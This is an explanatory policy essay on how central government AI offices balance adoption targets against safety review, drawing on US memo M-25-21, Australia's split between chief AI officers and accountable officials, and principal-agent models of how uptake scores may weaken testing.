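# Adoption targets and safety review in central government AI offices

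## What is an AI office asked to do, and how does a safety gate work?

A central AI office is a government body or senior official responsible for artificial intelligence across a whole government or department. Many governments have given that office two jobs. Promotion means getting AI used more widely or sooner. Assurance means testing and reviewing AI uses and, where needed, stopping them. An office that does both has a dual mandate. Governments can also separate the jobs by giving them to different units or officials within one organisation (functional separation) or to different organisations (structural separation).

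Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a US memorandum better known as M-25-21, is the clearest written example of a dual mandate. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. His memo of 3 April 2025 requires every agency to have a Chief AI Officer (CAIO), a senior official who leads its work on AI. The White House's fact sheet on the new policy, *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (dated 7 April by the trade news site MeriTalk), describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy."

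The appendix to M-25-21 describes the job in more detail. CAIOs must promote AI adoption across the agency and advise its head on AI investment. They must also set up the process for deciding which uses are risky, arrange for independent review of those uses, oversee compliance with the safeguards and keep a central record. They certify trials that run without the full safeguards, and only they can waive a safeguard. Because the duty to promote AI is agency-wide, it covers tools that the same official may have to hold back. The White House describes a division that the appendix does not contain, in which CAIOs promote lower-risk AI and mitigate the risks of higher-impact AI, so the two jobs need not conflict.

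An adoption target is a numerical measure of uptake or speed on which an office is judged, such as users, AI projects in operation, time to deployment or savings. M-25-21 contains no such figure. It does require the larger agencies to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI, with goals for their "AI maturity", and the fact sheet promises an assessment of how mature each agency's adoption is. These provisions set a direction and a way to track progress, but they fall well short of a quota.

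### What makes a check a gate

An assurance gate is a check that an AI use must pass before an agency deploys it or continues using it. It counts as a gate only if failing it stops the deployment or use. A reviewer's critical memo or an official's completed form can be useful and can inform a gate decision, but a project can go ahead regardless of either.

M-25-21 contains a gate in the full sense. Agencies must follow a set of minimum risk management practices for uses it classes as high-impact, and an agency that finds such a use out of compliance "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality." Each agency must also publish a use case inventory, a yearly list of its AI uses, but the inventory is not itself a gate. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes a multiple-choice question on whether an independent review has taken place. An agency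 that truthfully answers "no" has completed the inventory correctly, and the answer has consequences only because of the separate duty to discontinue noncompliant uses.

Agencies mostly enforce that duty themselves. When OMB was preparing M-24-10, the 2024 memo that M-25-21 replaced, some members of the public wanted it to make agency budgets conditional on compliance. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that it had several means of oversight, but it declined to commit in advance to such penalties.

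There is a practical case for leaving the gate inside agencies. Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that agencies reported more than two thousand AI uses in 2024, from spotting invasive bullfrogs to assessing suicide risk among veterans, and that OMB has a single technical office. OMB could not judge all these uses, and it lacks the expertise to judge many of them. So it wrote requirements that it can check without knowing the field, which concern procedure far more than results. The drawback is that OMB can much more easily confirm that an agency tested a tool than that the tool was good enough.

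Canada's gate works differently. According to Friedler and Selbst, a department answers a questionnaire that yields a risk score, and the only solid barrier to deployment is the approval that score requires. An assistant deputy minister can approve a system in the two lower risk tiers, the head of the department must approve one in the third, and the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB, must approve one in the top tier.

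### A benefits tool goes through the gate

Suppose a federal agency that pays disability benefits has a long backlog. It buys software that scores each new claim and sorts it into a queue for either quick approval or full examination. The steps in this invented example come from M-25-21.

The agency first has to classify the tool. M-25-21 counts AI as high-impact if an agency uses what it produces as a principal basis for a decision or action, and that decision or action has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The appendix lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and one of them covers deciding benefit claims, so the sorter is presumed to be high-impact. Keeping a caseworker in charge of the final decision doesn't automatically change that, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But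 a footnote allows for AI that sits within a high-impact process without being the principal basis for what the agency decides. Our agency could argue that the sorter merely orders the work and that caseworkers make the decisions. Whether that's true would depend on how caseworkers use the sorter in practice, for instance on how often they depart from its sorting.

Next, the agency must test the software before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and prepare a plan for mitigating risks. If the vendor won't share its code, model or data, the agency must find another method, such as querying the service and observing the output, or giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results, though the second option leaves the vendor to run the test on its own product. In this example, the agency might run five thousand closed claims through the software and count how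 many valid ones it sends to the slow queue, but M-25-21 sets no pass mark for that count.

The agency must also complete a written impact assessment before launch. It covers the tool's purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process; the quality of the data and the model's fitness for the job; possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties; costs and savings; and a schedule for reassessment. For the claims tool, the hard part would probably be assessing the effects on claimants whose conditions are rare or badly documented, since past decisions offer the least guidance about them.

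The assessment then goes to an independent reviewer. Under M-25-21, the reviewer works within the agency, must have had no part in developing the tool, and identifies concerns or gaps. The agency must include the reviewer's comments in the file and show them to whoever accepts the risk. The reviewer has no power to refuse the tool, and the memo does not prevent the reviewer from reporting to the CAIO or to the head of the division that wants it.

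A named official then accepts the risk by signing the assessment. Agencies must let trained and accountable officials do this "at the lowest appropriate level", and Vought encourages agencies to pick people who answer for the mission outcome of the AI use. In our case, that would be the head of the claims division. This choice has some merit because she knows the work and will take the blame if valid claims are mishandled. But she will also take the blame for the backlog, and the software is her best hope of clearing it.

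After launch, the agency must monitor the tool for adverse effects and for changes in the software or its context, train the caseworkers who act on its output, and provide a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by decisions made using the tool must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and the agency may use an existing appeals process. Where appropriate, it must also give users and the public a way to send feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following all these practices for high-impact tools already in service.

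### Four ways round or out

Our agency need not take the tool through every step. It has four alternatives, and officials inside the agency decide on all of them.

It can reclassify the tool into a lower risk category so that the gate no longer applies. An "appropriate agency official" makes this determination and notifies the CAIO in writing. The CAIO can overturn the determination at any time and must supply it to OMB on request. The memo also requires a public summary of each determination. However, OMB's 2025 reporting guidance sets out a procedure and a publication date only for waivers. For reclassification, it includes little more than an inventory question on whether the use is high-impact.

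The agency can also call the deployment a pilot, which is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the CAIO certifies it and tracks it centrally. People who deal with the tool should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency should still apply the minimum practices "where practicable". The memo sets no maximum scale or duration. A six-month trial in one regional office would presumably qualify, though it would sort real people's claims. It would also leave little record, because OMB requires answers to the inventory's questions on testing, review and appeals only for high-impact uses in full deployment.

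A waiver is a recorded decision that a use may go ahead without one or more of the required safeguards. Only the CAIO can grant one, and the CAIO cannot delegate the decision. The CAIO must find in writing, based on a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, that meeting the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." A CAIO could try to cite a severe claims backlog as the second ground, but the agency would have to defend that reading openly. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within thirty days, recertify it each year, and publish a justification, so waivers leave a better record than the other ways to keep a tool running without the full safeguards.

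Finally, the agency can retire the tool. Retirement does not bypass the gate, and it may mean that the gate has worked, since the memo requires agencies to discontinue non-compliant uses. The decision belongs to "the agency", with no official named. A retired use is listed as retired in one more inventory and can then be left out. The inventory has no field for the reason, so an outsider cannot readily tell whether a tool failed its safeguards or its contract ran out.

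### What changed from the 2024 memo

The dual mandate is older than M-25-21. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10, had already made CAIOs responsible for advocating the benefits of AI within their agencies and to the public. Of the twenty-one duties it listed, ten concerned coordination, four promotion and seven the management of risk. Vought's shorter list in M-25-21 opens with promotion. It keeps the duty to oversee compliance but drops a duty to establish controls that keep non-compliant AI out of use. Still, the difference is one of emphasis. In 2024, some commenters wanted OMB to hold AI projects back until preliminary work under the president's executive order was complete, and OMB replied that promoting innovation was "a core objective".

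Friedler, who contributed to the 2024 memo while working at the White House, and Selbst were struck by how much of it survived. The definition of AI, the CAIO post, the presumption for listed uses and the duty to stop non-compliant ones all remain. Two safeguards for individuals are gone. Under M-24-10, an agency had to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and had to maintain ways for them to opt out, with some exceptions. A claimant in our example can still appeal, but she may never learn that AI was involved in the decision.

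The wording of the waiver test is the same in both memos, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the "unacceptable impediment" ground as more permissive than the earlier standard. The analysis is right that the pilot exemption is new. In 2024 OMB encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing, with strong safeguards, but offered no general exemption for them. Reclassification also became easier. Young's 2024 memo reserved that decision to the CAIO, who needed a documented risk assessment and had thirty days to report it to OMB. The new memo, M-25-21, is stricter in one respect, because agencies can no longer ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. That extension was the only way past the deadline that required permission from outside the agency.

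M-25-21 also changed the CAIO's part in independent review, weakening the review but possibly making the reviewer more independent. Under M-24-10, the reviewer could be the CAIO, an agency AI oversight board, or another office already responsible for testing and evaluation. The agency's chief advocate for AI could therefore be its independent reviewer, provided that he or she had not been directly involved in developing the system. Under M-25-21, the CAIO sets up the review process, and any uninvolved person in the agency can do the reviewing, which could put more distance between reviewer and advocate. But the 2024 review had to ensure that the system worked as intended and that its expected benefits outweighed its potential risks, and agencies were not to use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh those risks. The reviewer now supplies comments, and the head of our claims division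 can satisfy the review step by reading them and signing, even if she disagrees.

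## How do governments score uptake, and who holds the gate?

Under M-25-21, the head of a claims division can sign off on a tool that she needs to clear her own backlog. She faces more pressure to sign if somebody is measuring adoption. An adoption target can be based on the number of AI uses, the share of staff who use AI tools, how quickly tools go live, or the money or hours saved. The United States, Australia and the United Kingdom push for adoption across their civilian agencies without setting a single numerical target that every agency must meet. China and the emirate of Abu Dhabi have published numerical targets.

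### What the targets count

A count of AI uses shows how widely an organisation uses AI across its work, provided that people agree on what counts as one use. Australian policy defines a use as a specific application of AI to particular objectives or tasks. Under that definition, summarising documents and generating images with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose office assistant, would be two uses. But the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found in a 2026 audit that the country's patent office, IP Australia, counted Copilot as one. IP Australia could therefore raise its total by reading the definition more carefully, without granting patents any sooner. Six commercial AI tools it licensed were also missing from both its inventory and its stocktake.

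The crudest measure of uptake, the share of agencies that use AI at all, has little room left to rise in Australia. IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* reports that 87 per cent of agencies in a National Archives survey in late 2025 already used it. Publicity is usually the only consequence of such counts. US agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, but M-25-21 does not tie funding to the length of the list.

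The share of staff using AI tools is easier to define, but offices often count the licences an agency has bought instead. IP Australia began with 300 Copilot licences and had allocated 608 by the end of May 2026, enough for 51 per cent of its employees. It had told staff to complete a training module before getting a licence, but by September 2025 only 31 per cent of licence holders had done so. The first real total for the Australian government as a whole came only after a senator asked for it. According to iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites*, the answers showed about 29,000 paid Copilot licences across 67 bodies.

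Counting logins would be better than counting licences, but staff may log in because a manager is watching. An office that has paid for thousands of licences also needs staff to use them before the contract comes up for renewal, whether or not the work improves.

There is still a decent safety argument for wanting the share to rise. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed seventeen people involved with public-sector AI in Britain. Some described council staff secretly putting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT, and one reported an increase of well over a thousand users a month in council traffic to it. Higher uptake of an approved tool makes government safer if the tool replaces that habit, but a count that covers only the approved tool can't show whether it has.

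Speed of deployment is the measure most directly affected by the gate, because safety review takes time. Australia's government platform, GovAI, can speed deployment without necessarily shortening any tests, because it gives agencies one connection to models from several companies and spares them separate contract negotiations. But speed can also rise because an agency picks easy tools, starts counting late or cuts testing. If the division head at the benefits agency is judged on days to launch, an obvious way to save days is to shorten the claims sorter's trial on five thousand closed claims. Her score would be the same whether she saved a fortnight on contracts or on testing. The Pentagon has adopted speed measures for AI, while the civilian deadlines in Australia's plan apply mostly to policies, platforms and appointments.

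Money or time saved comes closest to what the public might care about, but it is easy to get wrong. In *Use, Sentiment, Impact*, Adam Starr describes an employee of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) who automated a calculation that his unit does about 11,000 times a year. Each calculation took five to ten minutes by hand, so the saving is roughly 900 to 1,800 hours a year, before subtracting the time someone still has to spend checking the worksheets. Pensioners benefit only if staff spend the freed hours on their cases.

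Some agencies never calculate their savings. After IP Australia's board named AI adoption as an emerging risk in 2019, it asked for a plan to estimate and track time savings and quality improvements. ANAO found no evidence that anyone had started the plan. If a treasury deducted expected savings from an agency's budget in advance, the agency would need the tool to balance its books, which would put pressure on the safety review. Australia has so far signalled a different approach. In the Department of Finance's ministerial briefing *AI in Government* (2026), officials say they do not intend to use AI to remove jobs. Savings there have to come as faster or better work, which is harder to enter in a budget.

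### The United States: many measures and no quota

The White House is pushing US civilian agencies to adopt AI but has set no government-wide numerical target. Its promised maturity assessments could reward careful checking as well as wide use, depending on what the assessors count. M-25-21 leaves the power to block an AI use with officials inside each agency.

OPM has built its own scorecard. Starr, who works there, wants to know whether staff use AI tools, whether they like them and whether the agency's business improves. To find out whether staff like the tools, OPM asks them whether they would recommend its approved tools to a colleague, then subtracts the percentage of detractors from the percentage of promoters. The score can range from −100 to +100. OPM as a whole scored +17.9, but the Office of the Director scored +95.7 (22 of its 23 respondents were promoters) and Retirement Services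 scored −38.1. To measure whether business improves, Starr would use figures the agency already tracks, such as the days it takes to process a retirement case.

Tracking processing times is a good choice because the number of licences can double while retirement cases take as long as ever. Survey respondents gave their lowest scores when asked whether the approved tools were improving their unit's work, and Starr concludes that use is so far running ahead of the impact staff notice.

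None of this measures safety, though. An office could score well on use, sentiment and processing times while wrongly rejecting more claims. When OPM asked what held people back, 47.5 per cent cited lack of time to learn or experiment, 34.3 per cent accuracy and reliability, and 23.8 per cent security or sensitive data. Starr treats these as fixable problems of capacity and trust. They may be, but a caseworker who distrusts a tool's accuracy may be right, in which case low use is the correct outcome and a campaign to raise it would do harm.

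His remedy for the low-scoring teams is to build AI into the systems they work in. For Retirement Services, this would mean using AI in casework on people's pensions. M-25-21 presumes deciding benefit claims to be a high-impact use, so pursuing a better score may lead OPM away from drafting and towards work where a gate matters much more.

The rewards for uptake are small. OPM gives $1,000 bonuses to employees who innovate with AI. Starr has published scores by unit and uses them to decide where to invest, but he describes no penalty for a low score.

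A shared platform makes some uptake easy to count. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs common services for other agencies, launched USAi, where federal staff can try models from several companies and agencies can see usage figures on a dashboard. GSA also has an AI safety team, which reviews uses within GSA. Under M-25-21, safeguards apply to each particular use of AI, and the agency deploying the AI must apply them. If another agency wants to use a model to sort benefit claims, neither USAi nor GSA's safety team determines whether it may do so.

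### Australia: one official to push, another to answer for risk

Australia has tried to give the jobs of promoting AI and overseeing its safety to different people. Since late 2024 its agencies have had to name an accountable official (AO), who answers for AI governance and high-risk uses. The government's AI plan of November 2025 added a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) to drive adoption. The Department of Finance's *Chief AI Officers* (2025), an information pack for agencies, describes the division this way: "CAIOs' job is to push; AOs' job is to ensure we push safely." The American CAIO, by contrast, both promotes AI and grants waivers.

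The pack is less clear about what happens when CAIOs and accountable officials disagree. CAIOs are to work with the risk boundaries that accountable officials set, but Finance does not specify a veto or a way to settle disputes. Alex Roberts, of Finance's AI Delivery and Enablement unit (AIDE), has written that CAIOs lead the transformation and accountable officials enable it by providing frameworks that let agencies adopt AI confidently. "Enable" is an odd word for the accountable officials' role, since they will sometimes have to refuse.

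The centre of government has a similar split. AIDE, the adoption unit, sits in Finance, while the Digital Transformation Agency handles AI governance and is setting up an AI Review Committee for high-risk uses. The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary budget hearing, puts four-year funding at A$28.9 million for the adoption unit and A$7.7 million for the governance work and the committee. The ratio proves little on its own, since a review committee is cheap to run and agencies do most of their own checking. More importantly, the committee is not a gate, because its advice is non-binding and an agency can go ahead against it. The finance minister, whose department runs the adoption unit, also formally appoints the committee's members.

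In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, which lists the plan's deliverables, sets no numerical target for uptake. It schedules prototype adoption metrics for mid-2026 and tracking for late 2026, and Finance was still designing the metrics in May. OAIC's *Instrument of Appointment Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer*, issued by the head of the privacy regulator, makes its CAIO accountable for driving adoption but also gives no figure. Australia therefore strongly promotes adoption in general but has no scored target, though the metrics would make one easy to add.

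The scheme's firmest target was the appointment of chief AI officers (CAIOs), due by 30 June 2026. On 22 May, 37 of the 104 bodies then required to appoint one had done so. According to Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026), the total including bodies under no obligation rose from 56 on 15 June to 113 a fortnight later. By 1 July, all but two of the 106 required agencies had complied. The National Environmental Protection Agency had only come into existence that day, and the Inspector-General of Taxation now appears on the list of appointments in GovAI's *A new leadership role for a new era of public service*. Most of a year's progress came in the final weeks. Information Age understood that the new officers would get no extra pay and that their planned meetings with the Digital Transformation Agency had yet to begin.

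Nobody has published a comparable figure for agencies that gave both jobs to one person. GovAI's list names agencies but not officials. The best early evidence is iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers* (2025), for which reporters asked thirty departments and agencies about their plans. Fourteen described at least some of their plans, and two of them, the Australian Federal Police and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), intended to combine the roles. Finance had allowed this mainly with smaller agencies in mind, and neither of these is obviously small.

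ASIC went ahead with the change in March 2026, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*, a page on a site that uses AI models to compare versions of agencies' public AI statements. IP Australia had done the same in February. That makes two confirmed cases and one reported plan among more than a hundred agencies, though the true number could be much higher.

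IP Australia argued to the auditors that appointing two officials would create a "dichotomy" between driving adoption and answering for risk, which would be inconsistent with its risk culture. The argument has some merit, because someone who answers only for risk gets no credit for a useful tool and plenty of blame for a bad one, so it is easier for them to refuse. Finance's pack includes the same concern. Its table of possible candidates lists excessive caution and too little involvement in AI's strategic potential as drawbacks of choosing the accountable official as CAIO. The pack covers the opposite risk, that the advocate might go easy on the checks, only on a later page about "tensions" between advocate and guardian. Finance recommends on that page that agencies make explicit how a single official will manage these tensions.

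Of the thirty AI tools at IP Australia, an agency that combined the roles, thirteen had a completed and endorsed risk assessment, five had a draft and twelve had nothing on file. A panel of in-house specialists had been assessing the tools already in use, and in August 2025 it expected to need another six to twelve months. By April 2026 the agency had paused that work until it finished a review of its AI governance.

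It would be unfair to blame the dual appointment for the backlog, which is older than the appointment. IP Australia introduced its risk assessments only in December 2024, after some of the tools had been running for years. ANAO judged the use of AI in patent work largely effective, and none of the tools decides an application. Every tool with a risk rating was rated low risk, except a public chatbot rated medium. Still, a count of uptake would include all thirty of the agency's tools.

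Giving the two roles to different people doesn't guarantee much independence either. At the foreign affairs department, the chief information officer was the accountable official and the CAIO reported to him. iTnews presented this as a problem for the CAIO, who is supposed to challenge his or her own boss. It might be an advantage for assurance, because the person answerable for risk outranks the person promoting AI, though a chief information officer also has technology to deliver. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, instead has the two officials share responsibility for approvals. According to APS AI Tracker's *Administrative Review Tribunal*, in April 2026 it made its CAIO, who is charged with adoption, jointly responsible for AI approvals with the chief information officer.

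Other agencies divided the roles more cleanly. The Electoral Commission made its chief information officer CAIO and, as APS AI Tracker's *Australian Electoral Commission* records, later moved the accountable role to the head of corporate services and governance. The Department of the Senate's *AI transparency statement* names two people, the Clerk Assistant and the Usher of the Black Rod, so even a small agency can evidently find a second official.

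APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority* shows that in June 2026 the communications regulator replaced its commitment to regular steering-committee review of medium- and high-risk AI projects with periodic monitoring and a power to pause or stop systems. An explicit power to stop systems is valuable, but the regulator can use it only if someone is watching them. The regulator had appointed a CAIO four months earlier, but it was also rewriting its statement to fit a new version of government policy, so the sequence alone doesn't show that promoting AI weakened the review.

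### The United Kingdom and the European Union: safety bodies with a different job

In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology houses the Government Digital Service, the AI Security Institute and the Incubator for AI, which builds tools for the public sector. Builders and testers are therefore in separate units under one minister. The institute studies the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses, but it is not a regulator, and a department does not need its permission to put a claims sorter into service.

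The department itself decides. Lyu and colleagues describe the national framework as five non-statutory principles, including safety, fairness and accountability. They cite research which found that public bodies use impact assessments and audits only sporadically. Their own interviews centred on local councils and special educational needs, so they are weak evidence about practice in central ministries. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of 2025 urged the public sector to "rapidly pilot and scale" AI, but it set no share of staff or number of uses that each department must reach.

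The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, both supports AI innovation and enforces the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. This work mostly concerns companies, whereas the American and Australian officials promote and check AI inside their own agencies. An EU official who is strict with a model might set back a European firm, but she has no backlog of her own that the model would clear. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the AI Office shares enforcement with the wider Commission and with national institutions.

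The EU's Digital Decade programme aims for 75 per cent of businesses to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. This target is a poor score for one office because it measures the whole economy's progress and counts firms that rent cloud services but use no AI. More important for safety review, Prabhakar and colleagues report that EU legislators used a 2026 regulation to revise the schedule for several of the AI Act's obligations on high-risk systems.

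### Governments that publish a number

Abu Dhabi's digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 comes much closer to a quota. It commits the government to more than two hundred AI solutions and the automation of all its processes, with the aim of becoming the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. The United Arab Emirates' federal government followed in 2026 with plans to use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, in government. Abu Dhabi's headline figures cover tools and automated processes, but not tools that failed a test. An outsider can find out how many tools are planned far more easily than who could refuse one.

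That imbalance is common. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) compared 135 countries using evidence up to September 2025. Fewer than one in five required disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems, and 28 had set up independent oversight bodies for AI. A government can publish an adoption target quickly, but it takes years, and attracts little publicity, to build a register of the systems it runs and have someone outside the agency inspect it.

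China's adoption targets are the highest, and responsibility for them is the hardest to assign. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" initiative that call for new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The guidelines cover six broad fields, including public governance. A city could raise the rate by giving every clerk an AI assistant, even if few of them used it.

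China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, coordinates the initiative, while the Cyberspace Administration oversees the security assessment and registration of generative AI services that could shape public opinion. China therefore formally separates promotion from assurance. But the assessment and registration requirements cover services offered to the public, so a tool that an agency uses internally to sort claims could fall outside them.

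## Why might scoring uptake weaken safety review?

An official who has to both promote AI and check it has limited working hours, and an adoption target affects how she divides them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the general problem, in which an employer wants an employee to do two tasks but can measure the results of only one. Its main example is a schoolteacher. Test scores show whether her pupils have learned basic skills, but not whether they have become more curious or better at thinking for themselves, so paying her by test scores gives her a reason to neglect everything outside the test.

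A central AI office can measure how well it promotes AI more easily than how well it tests it. It can count users or days to launch, but the benefit of good testing is mostly in preventing accidents, and there is no way to count accidents that didn't happen.

### The multitask model

Let t₁ be an official's effort on promotion and t₂ her effort on assurance. She bears a personal cost C, which depends on both efforts, and the public gains a benefit B. The government can't see either effort. It sees only uptake, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck or measurement error, and it pays her a fixed salary plus α for each unit of x. If she is to do some of both tasks, the best rate of reward is

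α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what the public gains from a little more promotion and a little more assurance, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder extra assurance becomes as she does more promotion. C₂₂ is how much harder extra assurance becomes as she does more assurance, and C₁₁ is the same measure for promotion. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of assurance that one more unit of promotion displaces, so the numerator is the value of extra promotion minus the value of the assurance it displaces. The denominator reduces the reward further if she dislikes risk (r) and the measure of uptake is noisy (σ²).

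Suppose an extra hour of promotion is worth 3 to the public and displaces half an hour of checking. If an hour of checking is worth 4, the top line is 3 − 2 = 1, so even with a perfect measure of uptake the government should reward promotion at only a third of its apparent value. If an hour of checking is worth 8, the top line is 3 − 4 = −1. A negative reward would encourage officials to hold uptake down, which they could do without effort, so the government should offer no reward at all, however accurately it measures uptake. This happens whenever B₁ < B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂, meaning that the public loses more from the checking an hour of promotion displaces than it gains from the promotion.

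If an hour spent on one task is an hour taken from the other, even a tiny reward for uptake draws all the effort away from checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder renovating a house. The owner can see whether he finishes on time but can't measure his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the owner does best to pay a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. They suggest this is why deadline clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, and rare in home remodelling. A reward for fast deployment would likewise do less damage if the government could specify a good test, but M-25-21 sets no pass mark, so agencies are closer to the homeowner's position.

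Real officials don't treat every hour as interchangeable, and the rewards for uptake in AI offices are small. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that we should expect weak formal rewards in government because agencies pursue several goals, can't measure some of them and often have no rival to be compared with. But he thinks career concerns matter at least as much there as in business. Officials make their names by pursuing a mission, and a mission that balances several goals may not be in their interest. A Chief AI Officer may well find it easier to become known for getting AI into every office than for introducing the right amount of it. If so, a published uptake score could change her behaviour even with no money attached.

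In slides for a lecture on his Nobel prize, Holmstrom (2018) lists BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as a case of "excessive output incentives at the expense of safety". The example illustrates his model but doesn't test it. He doesn't think such cases require wicked employees. According to MIT Sloan's account of the lecture, he said people feel they have to manufacture results to keep their jobs when so much is expected of them.

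If the multitask account is right, agencies should spend less time and money on testing after an adoption target arrives, with the largest drop where the same staff handle both adoption and testing. Paperwork should decline less, because OMB can see whether an agency has completed it. Researchers could therefore check whether agencies complete as many impact assessments as before but base them on fewer test cases. If test budgets shrank just as much in agencies with no target, the cause would probably be something else, perhaps general cuts.

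### Where an office draws the line

After testing, someone has to decide whether the tool is safe enough, and a target can affect that decision too. Suppose a system would bring a benefit of 10 but might do harm of 200. If p is the chance of harm, the expected harm is 200p, which is less than the benefit when p is below 5 per cent. An office with exactly the same priorities as the public would approve every such system with p below 5 per cent and refuse every one with p above it.

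Offices do not get credit and blame in proportion to a system's benefits and harms. Suppose a system brings a benefit of 10 and has a probability p of causing a harm of 200. An office that weighed both in full would approve it if p were no more than 5 per cent. An eager office gains another 10 for each deployment because its minister scores it on deployments, and it counts only half the harm because the rest falls on claimants who never learn that AI was involved. It compares 20 with 100p and approves systems with up to a 20 per cent chance of harm. A nervous office has no target. It gets credit for only half the benefit because the savings show up in another unit's budget, and its blame for a failure is double the actual harm. It compares 5 with 400p and rejects any system with more than a 1.25 per cent chance of harm.

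| Office | Gain from deploying | Loss if harm occurs | Approves up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the public's priorities | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Eager: extra 10 per deployment, half the harm | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Nervous: half the credit, double the blame | 5 | 400 | 1.25% |
| Nervous, with a reward of 15 per deployment | 20 | 400 | 5% |

The eager office would approve a system with a 10 per cent chance of harm, which would leave the public worse off by 10 on average (a benefit of 10 less an expected harm of 20). The nervous office would refuse a system with a 3 per cent chance of harm, which would have left the public better off by 4 on average. Drug regulators risk the same two errors when they decide whether to approve a medicine.

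The last row of the table shows the strongest case for scoring uptake, because a reward of 15 per deployment makes the nervous office draw the line exactly where it should. The Australian worry about over-cautious accountable officials is in effect about offices like this one. Whether a target does harm therefore depends partly on how cautious the office was before. But a flat reward can't be right for every system. If the benefit were only 2, the correct line would be 1 per cent, but the nervous office would still get its reward of 15 and approve up to 4 per cent. A count of deployments gives a trivial tool as much credit as a valuable one, so it distorts decisions most for the systems that offer the least benefit.

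The eager office also has less reason to test. Suppose three-quarters of the systems of some type carry a 1 per cent chance of harm and the rest carry 13 per cent, and only testing can tell them apart. The average chance is 4 per cent. An office that shared the public's priorities would approve an untested system for an average gain of 2. Testing would let it refuse the dangerous quarter and raise the average gain to 6, so the test would be worth up to 4 to that office. The eager office would approve both kinds whatever the test showed, so its staff see the test only as a delay. Even diligent and honest staff could see it that way. They could do so without being lobbied, which distinguishes this from regulatory capture, the steering of a regulator towards the interests of those it regulates.

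Outsiders could detect either error, with some difficulty. An office that has become more eager should approve more systems, and the additional systems should fail more often than those approved earlier. If most systems are harmless, though, the overall failure rate may hardly change, so outsiders would need to examine the systems that reviewers had doubts about. A nervous office should have few failures, a long queue and a list of refused systems that other agencies run without trouble. Failures are much easier to study than refusals, because a failed system may reach the newspapers, while the public rarely hears about the good that a refused one would have done.

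### Why two advocates may find out more than one neutral analyst

If an office eager for adoption has little use for bad news, a government might give the safety review to somebody neutral. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. The argument, which Tirole had sketched in an earlier lecture, depends on how to reward people for finding evidence.

Suppose the claims sorter is running as a pilot. The agency will extend it to every office if it has only evidence in favour, withdraw it if it has only evidence against, and otherwise leave the pilot as it is. Searching for evidence on either side takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. The quality of evidence is hard to write into a contract, so the agency can reward people only according to the decision it makes.

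One neutral analyst could instead do both searches and be rewarded whenever the agency moves in either direction. If she finds good evidence on both sides, it cancels out and the pilot continues, so the outcome looks the same as if she had done nothing. If each search succeeds with probability x = 0.6, she brings about a change 60 per cent of the time by searching one side, but only 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) by searching both, because exactly one search must succeed. The second search takes effort and lowers her chance of a reward, so she skips it. Tirole shows that when x is above one half, no reward based on the decision will get one person to search both sides.

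The agency can get both searches done by hiring two advocates. One looks only for reasons to extend the tool, and the agency pays him only if it extends it. The other looks only for reasons to withdraw it, on the same terms. If x is the chance that a search finds evidence and K is the cost of the effort, each advocate wins with probability x(1 − x), which here is 24 per cent. A prize of about 4.2K therefore just covers each advocate's effort, and the agency pays an average of 2K for the two searches. If evidence is harder to find, one analyst can do both jobs but costs more. At x = 0.3, she would need average pay of 3.5K. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the theory, also finds that partisan experts are cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

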